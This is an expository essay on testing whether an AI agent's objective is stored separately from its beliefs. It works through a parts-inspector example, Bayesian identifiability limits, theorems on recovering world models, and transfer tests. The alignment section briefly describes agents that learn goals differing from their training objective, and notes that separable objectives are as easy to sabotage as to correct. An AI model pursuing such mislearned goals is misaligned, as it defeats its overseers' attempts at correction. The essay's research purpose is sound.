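# Testing whether an AI agent's objective is separate from its beliefs

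## What it means for an objective to be separate from beliefs

An agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a chess program, a robot on an assembly line, or a person. Decision theory explains an agent's choices by what it is trying to achieve (its objective) and what it takes the world to be like (its beliefs). Programmers who write an agent by hand can keep these in two separate files. Most current AI agents are instead trained by an algorithm that adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the agent scores well. This procedure does not require the objective and the beliefs to be stored in separate places in the weights, so whether they are is an empirical question.

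The *policy* is the mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does. The *objective* is what the agent's choices promote, written as a function that scores outcomes: a reward, utility or payoff if higher is better, a cost if lower is better. The *world model* is the agent's internal account of which states are likely, how observations arise from them and what actions lead to. It includes a *prior*, the probability of each state before the current observation, and a *likelihood*, the probability of an observation given each possible state. The likelihood fixes how much the observation should count. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of each state $s$ once the observation $o$ is in:

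$$P(s\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'}P(o\mid s')\,P(s')}$$

The objective enters only after this. For each available action $a$ the agent averages the cost $C(s,a)$ over the states, weights each state by its posterior, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^*(o)=\arg\min_a\sum_s P(s\mid o)\,C(s,a)$$

The objective and beliefs are separate on paper because the first formula contains no cost, and the second depends on the prior and likelihood only through the posterior.

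### The parts inspector

Suppose an agent inspects machine parts and must keep or discard each one. A part is faulty with probability 0.2. A sensor's alarm goes off for 80% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones. The agent's loss is 3 for keeping a faulty part, 1 for discarding a sound part, and 0 for a correct decision.

Out of 100 parts, 20 are faulty, and 16 of those trigger the alarm. The other 80 are sound, and 16 of those trigger it too. Since 16 of the 32 alarms come from faulty parts, the posterior probability of a fault after an alarm is 0.5. The alarm stays silent for the other 68 parts, 4 of which are faulty, so the posterior without an alarm is about 0.06.

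If a part is faulty with probability $p$, keeping it costs $3p$ on average and discarding it costs $1-p$. These are equal at $p = 0.25$, so the inspector should discard any part whose posterior probability of being faulty is above 0.25.

| Signal | Share of parts | Posterior | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of discarding | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | Discard |
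| Silence | 0.68 | about 0.06 | about 0.18 | about 0.94 | Keep |

Out of every 100 parts, this policy throws away 16 sound ones and lets 4 faulty ones through, at a total cost of 28, or 0.28 per part. No policy that relies on this sensor does better.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The inspector's objective is separate from its beliefs" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, which is behavioural, the inspector acts as if it had separate components: when the costs, the prior or the likelihood changes, its choices change as the formulas require. A tester can check this from outside by changing one of these quantities, telling the inspector, and observing what it does before it receives any feedback.

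A stronger, representational claim is that the agent holds the posterior in one internal variable and the costs in another. Testing this requires examining the agent's internals, because an agent could behave correctly without having either variable. For example, a lookup table could list the correct action for every combination of costs, prior, sensor accuracy and signal. It would give the correct action for every combination listed, but none of its entries would represent a probability or a cost.

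The claim that matters most in practice is that someone can change the objective or the beliefs without changing the other. Storing them in distinct variables does not guarantee this. A network might hold the cost of a missed fault in one group of units and the posterior in another, but connect the two so that a higher cost makes each alarm count as stronger evidence of a fault. Raising the cost would then also raise the inspector's estimate of the probability that the part is faulty. A tester therefore has to measure the component that was supposed to stay the same. The tester also has to state how the edit was made, since an agent might keep its beliefs intact when a user states new costs in its input but lose some of them when an engineer retrains it.

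A high score in training supports none of these claims, and a lookup table with two rows is enough to show it:

- alarm: discard
- silence: keep

The table costs 0.28 per part, the same as an inspector that works through Bayes' rule every time, and no score on training data can distinguish the two. If the cost of discarding a sound part rises from 1 to 4, the threshold for discarding moves to 4/7, or about 0.57. The posterior after an alarm is still 0.5, so the right choice is now to keep the part. The table still discards it, at an expected cost of 2 rather than 1.5, so it fails the behavioural claim. It also fails the representational claim, because nothing in it corresponds to 0.2, 80% or 3.

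An engineer could edit the table by overwriting its first row with "keep", which would make it right for the new costs. The edited table would be equally right if the costs had never changed and faults had become rare, since a prior of 0.05 lowers the posterior after an alarm to about 0.17. There is therefore no fact about whether the overwrite changed a goal or a belief. Prior and cost can trade off in this way in much more capable agents too.

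*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a theorem that supports the objection that two-row tables are a toy and that an agent able to do anything difficult must have a world model somewhere. It gives an algorithm that converts the policy of an agent able to achieve long-horizon goals into a model of its environment with bounded error. The agent needs a more accurate model as its horizon lengthens or its success rate rises. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, the error bound is trivial, and the paper leaves open whether such agents need no world model or whether the theorem fails to capture them. The parts inspector is one of these agents, because each of its decisions concerns only the part in front of it.

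Training on one fixed objective weakens the conclusion further. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies policies that are optimal for a single reward function and finds that they do not contain full information about the environment. In the inspector example, with the original costs and sensor, the same two rows are optimal for any prior between about 0.08 and 0.57, so they contain very little information about how common faults are. Even where the 2025 theorem applies in full, it shows only that an outsider could recover a world model from the policy. It does not show that the agent keeps the model in a separate variable, or that the model would survive a change of goal.

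### Why the question matters for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. This is difficult partly because designers choose an objective function to train an agent on rather than writing its goals directly. The agent may learn motivations that do not match that function, which researchers call the inner alignment problem. If that happens, somebody has to correct the goal of an agent that is already competent.

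An agent's objective is easier to correct when it is separate from the agent's beliefs. Suppose a plant discovers that its inspector learned to treat missed faults as three times as bad as wasted parts, when the true ratio is the reverse. If the penalties for these errors are stored separately from everything else, the plant can change those two numbers and keep all that the inspector has learned about sensors and fault rates. Otherwise the plant has to retrain the inspector, which may damage that knowledge or leave part of the old objective in place. It is also harder to tell whether retraining worked. The inspector may discard fewer parts, as the plant wanted, but this might be because it now underestimates the fault rate, an error that would show up only later, in conditions nobody checked.

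Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* describes a training route on which the repair might be fairly easy. Large-scale training on text first produces a capable system, and supervised or reinforcement learning (training by reward) then specifies its goals. Ngo considers it conceivable that capability comes mainly from the first stage and goals mainly from the second. He calls it an open empirical question how much the first stage also shapes goals and the second also adds capability.

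Separation makes an agent's objective easier to change for whoever controls it, but doesn't by itself make the agent safe. Ngo gives the example of a tree search, an algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves and scores where they lead. If you flip the sign of every score, the search becomes very good at losing. Similarly, an inspector's costs are as easy to sabotage as they are to correct.

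### The orthogonality thesis

A related claim in the AI safety literature is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows a few exceptions, for instance that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. The thesis contradicts inevitabilist views, such as the idea that a sufficiently clever machine built to make paperclips would see that this is pointless and take up something nobler.

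The thesis, as Yudkowsky explains in *Orthogonality Thesis*, is that at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. It is "not meant to be true of every particular agent architecture". His counterexample is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent design that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to care about, say, diamonds in the outside world. He also describes a strong form of the thesis, in which making an agent that pursues a goal is no harder than achieving the goal. Neither form implies that one can replace an existing agent's goal.

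Bostrom notes that the thesis can draw support from David Hume's view that belief and motive are separate and that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. But he also lists ways the thesis could be true without Hume's view, including a highly intelligent system so alien that it has no clear functional counterpart of beliefs and desires. Because the thesis can hold for a mind with no beliefs and desires to separate, it cannot be evidence that a particular mind keeps them separate. In the inspector example, a collection of two-row tables, one for each possible set of costs, would supply an agent for every goal, but none of the tables would have an objective that anyone could edit. Bostrom adds in a footnote that even if it is logically possible for a superintelligent agent to have a chosen goal, giving it that goal is not necessarily easy in practice.

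### Whether training favours agents that mix the two

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren, 2023) makes the most direct argument that real agents' objectives will not be separate from their beliefs. It first considers agents that plan with a world model. A planner uses the model to predict what each action would lead to, a reward function ranks the results, and developers can swap any of the three parts without disturbing the others. But planning in full at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers train agents that skip it. *Model-free* reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to directly output actions, or estimates of how good each action is.

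For the inspector, this would mean storing the expected costs in the table above and never recalculating them. After an alarm, it looks up 1.5 for keeping and 0.5 for discarding. The 1.5 came from multiplying a cost of 3 by a probability of 0.5, and the inspector stored only the product. If the cost rises from 3 to 4, the figure should rise by 0.5, but the inspector cannot work that out from 1.5 alone. A cost of 2 and a probability of 0.75 would also have given 1.5, and raising the cost by 1 would then add 0.75. Beren makes the general point that a policy learned for one reward function may be really bad under another.

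Beren also argues that an agent that learns only from reward builds a world model containing only information that helps with that reward. It ignores everything else, and changing its goal later can't recover what it ignored. For example, an inspector trained to catch cracks has no reason to record which supplier each part came from, so it would have to start from nothing if the plant later wanted it to rank suppliers. Beren concludes that full separation is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, that different architectures will fall at different points along it, and that both humans and powerful deep learning systems are somewhere in between.

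In the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the essay, also titled *Orthogonality is expensive*, a reader objects that the essay argues against a different proposition from the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that for any goal there exists a possible AI that would pursue it, whereas the essay disputes that for any given AI one could swap in any goal. Another participant answers that people arguing about risk often rely on something stronger than the official thesis, a story in which a simple system with a silly goal grows vastly more intelligent and keeps the goal throughout.

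The objection is correct about the name, and a revised version of the essay concedes this by distinguishing orthogonality "in design" from orthogonality "at runtime" and claiming to discuss only the latter. The objection doesn't weaken the argument about efficiency, but that argument assumes a narrow range of tasks. If the inspector's training covers every combination of ten cost settings, ten priors and ten sensor accuracies, a table needs 2,000 rows to cover both signals, while the two formulas stay the same length. The separated solution may well be the more efficient one in that case. Which solution is more efficient therefore depends on what varied during training, and the essay, which reports no experiments, doesn't establish which one any actual agent uses.

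Ngo reaches a compatible view using Ben Garfinkel's *process* orthogonality thesis, which says that the process of making a system capable and the process of giving it goals can each vary without much affecting the other. Ngo proposes judging the thesis separately for each way of building agents. It holds for plain tree search. It holds less well for Deep Blue, IBM's chess engine, because its designers built in many chess-specific heuristics that they would have to replace for a different objective. It seems to hold even less well for typical machine learning, because an objective that is too simple never produces complex skills, and data that are too limited make some goals impossible to instil.

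Another objection applies even to agents whose architecture keeps the objective and the world model apart. The objective scores states, but the world model determines which states there are to score. Suppose the inspector learns that "faulty" covers both hairline cracks and harmless scratches. Its cost of 3 was attached to the old category, so it now has to decide what each new one costs, although nobody has changed its objective. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) relies on this kind of entanglement. The post grants that strange minds are possible and accepts from Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly. It then makes the much more ambitious claim that competition will push advanced systems towards valuing intelligence itself. That claim is speculative, but the post names observations that would count against it, such as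 increasingly capable models that keep their literal training targets while the concepts they use to describe the world change.

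## What an agent's choices can and cannot reveal

A tester who cannot look inside an agent can still put it in various situations, record what it chooses, and infer what it wants and believes. Economists and psychologists have long studied people this way. But the method has a limitation that would remain even with more data or a perfectly rational agent.

### Trading probability against cost

An agent that minimises expected cost uses a state's probability and the costs in that state only as a product. So pick any positive number $k(s)$ for each state, multiply the state's prior probability by it, and divide every cost in that state by it:

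$$P'(s)=\frac{k(s)\,P(s)}{K},\qquad C'(s,a)=\frac{C(s,a)}{k(s)},\qquad K=\sum_s k(s)\,P(s)$$

Dividing by $K$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Each product $P'(s)\,C'(s,a)$ equals $P(s)\,C(s,a)/K$, so whatever the agent observes, the expected costs of all its actions change in the same proportion. The action with the lowest expected cost therefore stays the same. This holds for any likelihood, so a better sensor would not help the tester.

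The parts inspector from the earlier example, here called the accurate inspector, has a prior of 0.2 that a part is faulty, and its costs are 3 for keeping a faulty part and 1 for discarding a sound one. A pessimistic inspector with the same sensor has a prior of 3/7, or about 0.43, and a cost of 1.4 for either mistake. Its probability of a fault is 15/7 times the accurate inspector's, and its cost of missing one is 7/15 as high. For sound parts, its probability is 5/7 as high and its cost is 7/5 as high. Probability times cost is therefore the same for both inspectors, at 0.6 for faulty parts and 0.8 for sound ones.

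After an alarm, the accurate inspector's posterior is 0.5, above its discard threshold of 0.25, and the pessimistic inspector's is 0.75, above its threshold of 0.5, so both discard the part. After silence, their posteriors are about 0.06 and 0.16, both below their thresholds, so both keep it. Because the two inspectors make the same decision about every part, their pairs of priors and costs are called *prior-cost metamers*. Experimenters have also tested such pairs on people.

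The difference still matters to the plant. If its real costs are 3 and 1, the pessimistic inspector has a false belief and a wrong objective that happen to cancel out. Correcting the belief exposes the wrong objective. Once the inspector learns the true fault rate, its posterior after an alarm falls to 0.5, exactly its threshold, so it becomes indifferent to whether it keeps the part.

*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, by Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, shows that the likelihood can also be traded off against the prior and the loss function. For a given sensory measurement, the three can be rescaled against each other without changing the best response, as long as their product stays constant. For instance, an inspector with a prior of 0.5 and equal costs who thinks the alarm catches only 60% of faults also discards after an alarm and keeps after silence.

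Acerbi and his co-authors list three kinds of constraint that can remove the ambiguity:

- a theory of where the sensory noise comes from, which restricts the likelihood
- a reward scheme that the experimenter assumes people adopt as their loss function
- extra measurements, from separate experiments or from other conditions of the same one

How well these work depends on the design. The paper simulates people who reproduce short time intervals. In the baseline design, the estimates of sensory noise and motor noise traded off against each other and missed the true values. Of the four designs compared, one had a 79% chance of recovering the prior most accurately. In a second case, on speed perception, the recovered priors and noise were fairly robust. The ambiguity therefore does not ruin every experiment, but a tester should check for it before collecting data.

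### What a fee can reveal

To tell the two inspectors apart, the tester needs a cost that was not rescaled. A fee works if the tester knows that it matters as much to each inspector when the part is faulty as when it is sound. Suppose each inspector can pay for sensor readings, and a second reading of the same part errs independently of the first.

| | Accurate inspector | Pessimistic inspector |
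|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with no reading (keep) | 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 | 3/7 × 1.4 = 0.60 |
| Expected cost with one reading | 0.2 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 | 3/7 × 0.2 × 1.4 + 4/7 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 |
| **Most it would pay for the first reading** | **0.32** | **0.32** |
| Posterior after an alarm | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Expected cost if it stops there (discard) | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35 |
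| Expected cost with a second reading | 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.75 × 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 |
| **Most it would pay for the second reading** | **0.10** | **0.07** |

Before any reading, the two inspectors value the sensor equally. After an alarm, offering them a second reading at a price of 0.08 distinguishes them, because only the accurate inspector buys it. With a second reading, either inspector would discard the part if the alarm sounded again and keep it otherwise.

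The prices differ because the inspectors disagree about how often alarms happen. The accurate inspector expects an alarm for 32% of parts, and the pessimistic inspector expects one for about 46%. At the start, both expect that taking a second reading after every alarm will save 0.032 per part (0.32 × 0.10 for the accurate inspector, 0.457 × 0.07 for the pessimistic one). The pessimistic inspector expects to pay the fee more often for the same saving, so it will only accept a lower fee.

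This all assumes that the fee matters equally in both states. Suppose instead that a fee of 1 counts as 7/15 to the pessimistic inspector when the part is faulty and as 7/5 when it is sound, perhaps because the supplier refunds faulty parts and money is then less tight. After an alarm, a fee of 1 counts on average as 0.75 × 7/15 + 0.25 × 7/5 = 0.70, so the inspector will now pay up to 0.10 for the second reading, like the accurate inspector. Before any reading, the average under its beliefs is exactly 1, so it still pays up to 0.32 for the first. The two inspectors are again indistinguishable, and selling them more sensor readings cannot separate them.

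### State-independent utility

The fee relies on a standard assumption in decision theory. Ramsey, Savage, and Anscombe and Aumann showed how to represent a sufficiently consistent set of choices by one probability distribution over states and one utility function over outcomes. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) notes that the utility in this representation does not depend on which state is true. This independence makes the probabilities unique.

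Critics reply that the assumption is often false. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) considers a tester who wants to know how likely a woman thinks it is that her sick husband will recover. The tester could offer her bets, but money may be worth more or less to her depending on whether he recovers. Suppose she values a small sum paid if he recovers nine times as much as the same sum paid if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks recovery is 90% likely. If it is worth three times as much to her when he is alive to share it, she thinks recovery is only 75% likely. The paper lists insurance, legal judgments, property and medical decisions as other areas where utility depends on the state.

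*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes an agent's beliefs and the relative value it places on money in different states as duals. If we fix how much a little extra money is worth to the agent in one state relative to another, its choices determine its beliefs. Otherwise, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices between two-state bets.

A tester cannot establish that an agent's utility is state-independent by finding a state-independent utility that fits its choices. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that choices can show that such a utility exists, but showing that the agent actually has it requires other data. For example, a state-independent utility, combined with a prior that the inspector doesn't hold, fits everything the pessimistic inspector with the state-dependent fee does. Anyone who estimates a language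 model's utilities from its choices also has to make some assumption about which of the utilities that fit is the model's actual one.

An alternative is to collect preferences conditional on hypothetical information about the state. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* shows that these preferences can separate beliefs from a state-dependent utility if they satisfy a consistency axiom. They are hard to obtain, however, because ordinary choices do not reveal them.

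### Inferring goals when beliefs are known

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its policy and a model of its environment. With a single environment, the result is usually a range of reward functions. For example, given the true fault rate and sensor accuracies, the policy "discard after an alarm, keep after silence" is optimal whenever the penalty for missing a fault is between 1 and 16 times the penalty for wasting a sound part.

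Varying the environment narrows the range. If the tester lowers the fault rate and tells the inspector each time, the accurate inspector stops discarding after alarms when the rate falls below 1/13. At a rate of 1/13, the odds of a fault are 1 to 12 and an alarm raises them to 1 to 3, so the cost ratio must be 3. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) cites a result by Amin and Singh that generalises this: a tester can fully determine the reward only by knowing the optimal policy in several environments.

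But suppose the pessimistic inspector triples whatever odds of a fault it is told. Told a fault rate of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, it used odds of 3 to 4, which is its prior of 3/7. It too will stop discarding at 1/13, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it minds missed faults three times as much as wasted parts, when it minds them equally. Testing more fault rates won't correct the mistake, because the method assumes that the inspector believes what the tester believes.

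Choices reveal even less if the agent may not be rational. An inspector that minimises its expected costs makes the same choices as a perverse one that has the sign of every cost flipped and always picks the action it expects to cost the most. It also makes the same choices as one that has no preferences and just follows a two-row table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's preferences. For example, the rational inspector and the perverse one are about equally simple to describe but want opposite things.

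### Choices between short clips

In one setting, a learner can recover a person's goal even though the person's beliefs are wrong. Developers often train agents by showing a person two clips of behaviour and asking which is better. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), the person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and each step carries a penalty of 1. In clip A the robot takes one step and ends at the left edge. In clip B it takes two steps and ends closer to the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the right, will choose A.

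What the learner infers depends on how it supposes the person scored the clips:

| Model of the person's choice | Score of a clip | Effect of the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | rewards within the clip | none, so it gives A −1 and B −2 whatever the person expects next |
| Cumulative advantage | how good each move was compared with the best one | assumed correct, so a false belief in wrapping looks like a love of the left edge |
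| Bootstrapped return | rewards within the clip plus a value for its last state | absorbed by the value of the last state |

The bootstrapped return of a clip with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that ends in state $s_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is how well the person expects things to go from the last state on. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this form separates the goal from the beliefs under two conditions. One is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete, endless futures. The other is that the person ranks clips by the futures they imagine following them, and that in those imagined futures the starting point eventually stops mattering: the long-run share of time in each state is the same wherever the clip ended. Then at least one pair $(r, V)$ fits the person's choices between clips, and in every pair that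 fits, $r$ alone ranks complete futures as the person does. The imagined future may be completely wrong.

The proof needs both conditions. It subtracts from each reward the average reward that the person imagines for the long run. If that average is the same wherever the robot starts, the subtraction shifts all rewards equally and doesn't change the ranking of futures. If the person thinks one move would trap the robot for good and another would leave it free, the average depends on where the clip ended, and the proof no longer applies.

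An inspector has to choose while the fault is still hidden. The method avoids this problem because a clip shows the person the states. The person needs probabilities only to judge what comes next, not what happened in the clip, and two clips that end in the same state differ only in their rewards. The method still does not recover a world model, because $V$ mixes what the person expects with what they want.

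### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Knowing the objective is not enough to identify the agent's beliefs either, if the tester has watched the agent in only one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes generous assumptions: the observer sees the utility the agent obtains, the agent maximises expected utility according to its own world model, and that model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment already observed.

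The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the observed population, treatment 1 gives a good outcome in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. The hospital then considers using the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The paper constructs two world models that agree on everything in the original data. Under one, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

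The data limit the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 to between −0.4 and +0.8. If that range had excluded zero, the observer could have said which treatment the AI would avoid. Bellot and his co-authors give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one decision. The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the observed data. They also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

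*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that plan with a learned world model and asks how much of a loss came from a bad decision rule and how much from a bad model. It constructs environments in which the same record of events, however long, is consistent with the loss coming entirely from the rule, entirely from the model, or from any mix of the two. Any estimate from that record of how much of a loss $c$ came from the rule must therefore be off by at least $c/2$ in the worst case. The missing information can lie entirely in actions the agent never tried, so a tester can sometimes get it by intervening.

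### Recovering a world model by changing the environment

Two theorems show how much intervention can achieve. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent with a known utility function in an environment that a tester can change. The tester can set any environment variable to a chosen value or transform it, with any chosen probability, and can hide observations from the agent. The agent is told which change is in force and must do well without retraining. The setup assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility, and that the best policy depends on the environment.

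The parts inspector meets these conditions, because discarding a part doesn't change whether it was faulty. Suppose the tester knows that the costs are 3 and 1, so that the inspector is indifferent when the probability of a fault is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. The tester can now read off everything the accurate inspector's choices depend on:

1. Cover the sensor, and make the part faulty with probability $\alpha$. The inspector switches from keeping to discarding at $\alpha = 0.0625$. Solving $\alpha + (1-\alpha)p = 0.25$ gives a normal fault rate $p$ of 0.2.
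2. Uncover the sensor, and make the part sound with some probability instead. After an alarm, the inspector switches to keeping when this probability reaches 8/13. The fault rate is then 1/13, or odds of 1 to 12, so an alarm must multiply the odds by 4.
3. Go back to making parts faulty. After silence, the inspector switches to discarding when the probability reaches 13/28. The fault rate is then 4/7, or odds of 4 to 3, so silence must divide the odds by 4.

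The only alarm rates that fit both the second and third steps are 80% for faulty parts and 20% for sound ones.

The general proof repeats this trick. It mixes interventions in varying proportions, finds the mixtures at which the best action changes, and solves for the unknown probabilities. For an optimal agent, this recovers the full causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility, except in finely tuned environments where some variable has no effect on expected utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also tested how the errors grow in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables.

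The assumption about the range of changes is very hard to meet, because few testers can intervene on every variable in an agent's environment, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

### Recovering a world model by changing the goal

*General agents need world models* is the conference version of *General agents contain world models* and has the same theorem about long-horizon goals. In the theorem's setting, the environment stays fixed and the tester varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent fully observes the state, receives a goal as input and responds deterministically.

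Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3, and the tester wants to extract that number. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- step left first, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most $k$ times
- step right first, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than $k$ times

The robot's first step commits it to one of them. A robot that maximises its chance of success compares two binomial probabilities:

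| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Right |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Left |

As the tester raises $k$ from 0, the robot steps right until $k$ reaches 30 and left from then on. The switch happens at the median number of openings, which for $n$ presses with success probability $p$ is $\lfloor p(n+1)\rfloor$, here 30. Dividing by the 100 presses recovers $p = 0.3$. The tester only needs to see the robot's first step for each value of $k$, not whether the door opens.

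The robot need not be perfect. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate relative to the best possible policy, so that it always achieves at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance of success. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the robot may choose the worse option when the two are close, but it can then only switch at 29, 30 or 31, and the estimate stays between 0.29 and 0.31. For any $\delta$ below 1 the proof gives

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

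For a robot with $\delta = 0.9$, the tester's estimate could be off by up to 0.145 over 100 presses, but by at most 0.0145 over 10,000. This is why an agent that has some success at very long goals must encode an accurate model, even if it often fails.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as the theorem predicts when the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

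A second theorem in the conference paper shows that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes do not need a world model. The proof constructs an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of them from its policy.

The two approaches also recover different amounts of an agent's knowledge, because adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know this to cope with a tester who forces one of them to a new value.

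### Why a recoverable world model may not be separate

In both theorems, the tester already knows the objective and uses it with the agent's policy to recover the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the objective from the policy and the environment. Neither approach recovers both the objective and the environment from the policy alone. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that this is impossible even in principle without further assumptions.

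The recovered model also may not match what the agent believes. Suppose a tester applies the three steps above to the inspector that triples the odds of a fault and minds both mistakes equally. This inspector switches at exactly the same points as the accurate one, so the tester, assuming costs of 3 and 1, recovers a fault rate of 0.2 and concludes that the inspector has an accurate model. The true fault rate is 0.2, but the inspector believes it is 3/7. Richens and colleagues say that they aim to recover the true dynamics of the environment, not the agent's subjective model. They also offer a variant that does recover the subjective model, but it assumes that the agent has one and acts almost optimally according to it.

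Richens and colleagues also don't claim that the agent uses the recovered model, for planning or anything else. If the robot chose its first step from a list with an entry for each $k$ from 0 to 100, a tester could recover the number 0.3 just as well as if the robot used a network that computes binomial probabilities. The tester does the arithmetic that turns the list into a probability.

Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with the causal model can work out good policies for any other objective in the same environment. A tester with a table of the right choices for costs of 3 and 1, under every possible intervention on the parts and the sensor, could extract the fault rate and both alarm rates. The tester could then calculate that the inspector should keep parts after an alarm if the costs were reversed. But an inspector that follows the table would still discard them.

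## Designing separate changes of reward, prior and likelihood

A lookup table and an agent with separate components can make identical choices until conditions change. To tell them apart, a tester changes the reward, the prior or the likelihood and holds the other two fixed. A change of this kind is a *factorised intervention*, and an agent that responds correctly before it gets any feedback shows *transfer*. The procedure has six steps:

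1. Choose a task in which the tester can calculate the best policy for every setting of reward, prior and likelihood.
2. Train the agent on some combinations of settings and hold out others.
3. Confirm that the agent does well on the combinations it trained on.
4. Change one component, so that the agent faces a held-out combination, and announce the change.
5. Record the agent's choices before it gets any feedback on the new combination.
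6. Compare the choices with the best policy, and measure the two components that should have stayed the same.

### The Bayesian transfer test

The design comes from research on human vision and movement. Experiments had found that people often combine prior knowledge with sensory evidence about as well as Bayes' rule allows, and researchers began to ask whether the brain uses the rule. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued that near-ideal performance is necessary for the brain to be using the rule, but only weak evidence that it is. They showed how a process quite unlike Bayesian decision theory could combine perceptual cues almost optimally. They then proposed stronger "transfer criteria", which require someone to cope with a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new environment, without further learning.

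*Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) describes a test of whether a system can store and retrieve priors, likelihoods and gain functions (rewards) independently of one another. One example is a pointing task by Trommershäuser and colleagues, in which people spent several hundred trials practising quick touches on a green circle on a screen. The experimenters then introduced penalties for hitting an overlapping red circle and switched at random among six arrangements of the circles. This changed the rewards but left the scatter of each person's movements the same, so someone who had learned their own scatter during practice could work out at once how far to aim away from the red circle.

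The main rival explanation is that the learner uses a lookup table with a separate response for each pairing of prior and likelihood. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a learner needs feedback on a new pairing before it can respond well, whereas one that combines a stored prior with a stored likelihood adjusts immediately.

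Maloney and Zhang also describe the comparison test, a companion to the transfer test, in which the experimenter estimates a person's prior from two different tasks. If the estimates disagree, a single stored prior can't explain both sets of choices. A tester could estimate what fault rate the parts inspector believes in from its decisions to keep or discard parts, and again from the odds at which it would bet that a part is faulty.

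### The inspection rule as a sum

Write $f$ for faulty, $s$ for sound, $o$ for the sensor's signal, $C_m$ for the cost of a missed fault and $C_w$ for the cost of wasting a sound part. The inspector should discard a part when $C_m\,P(f\mid o) > C_w\,P(s\mid o)$. Applying Bayes' rule and taking natural logarithms turns it into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(f)}{P(s)}+\ln\frac{P(o\mid f)}{P(o\mid s)}+\ln\frac{C_m}{C_w}>0$$

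The terms are the log prior odds, the log likelihood ratio and the log cost ratio. Each component of the problem appears in exactly one term, so a factorised intervention should change one term and leave the other two unchanged.

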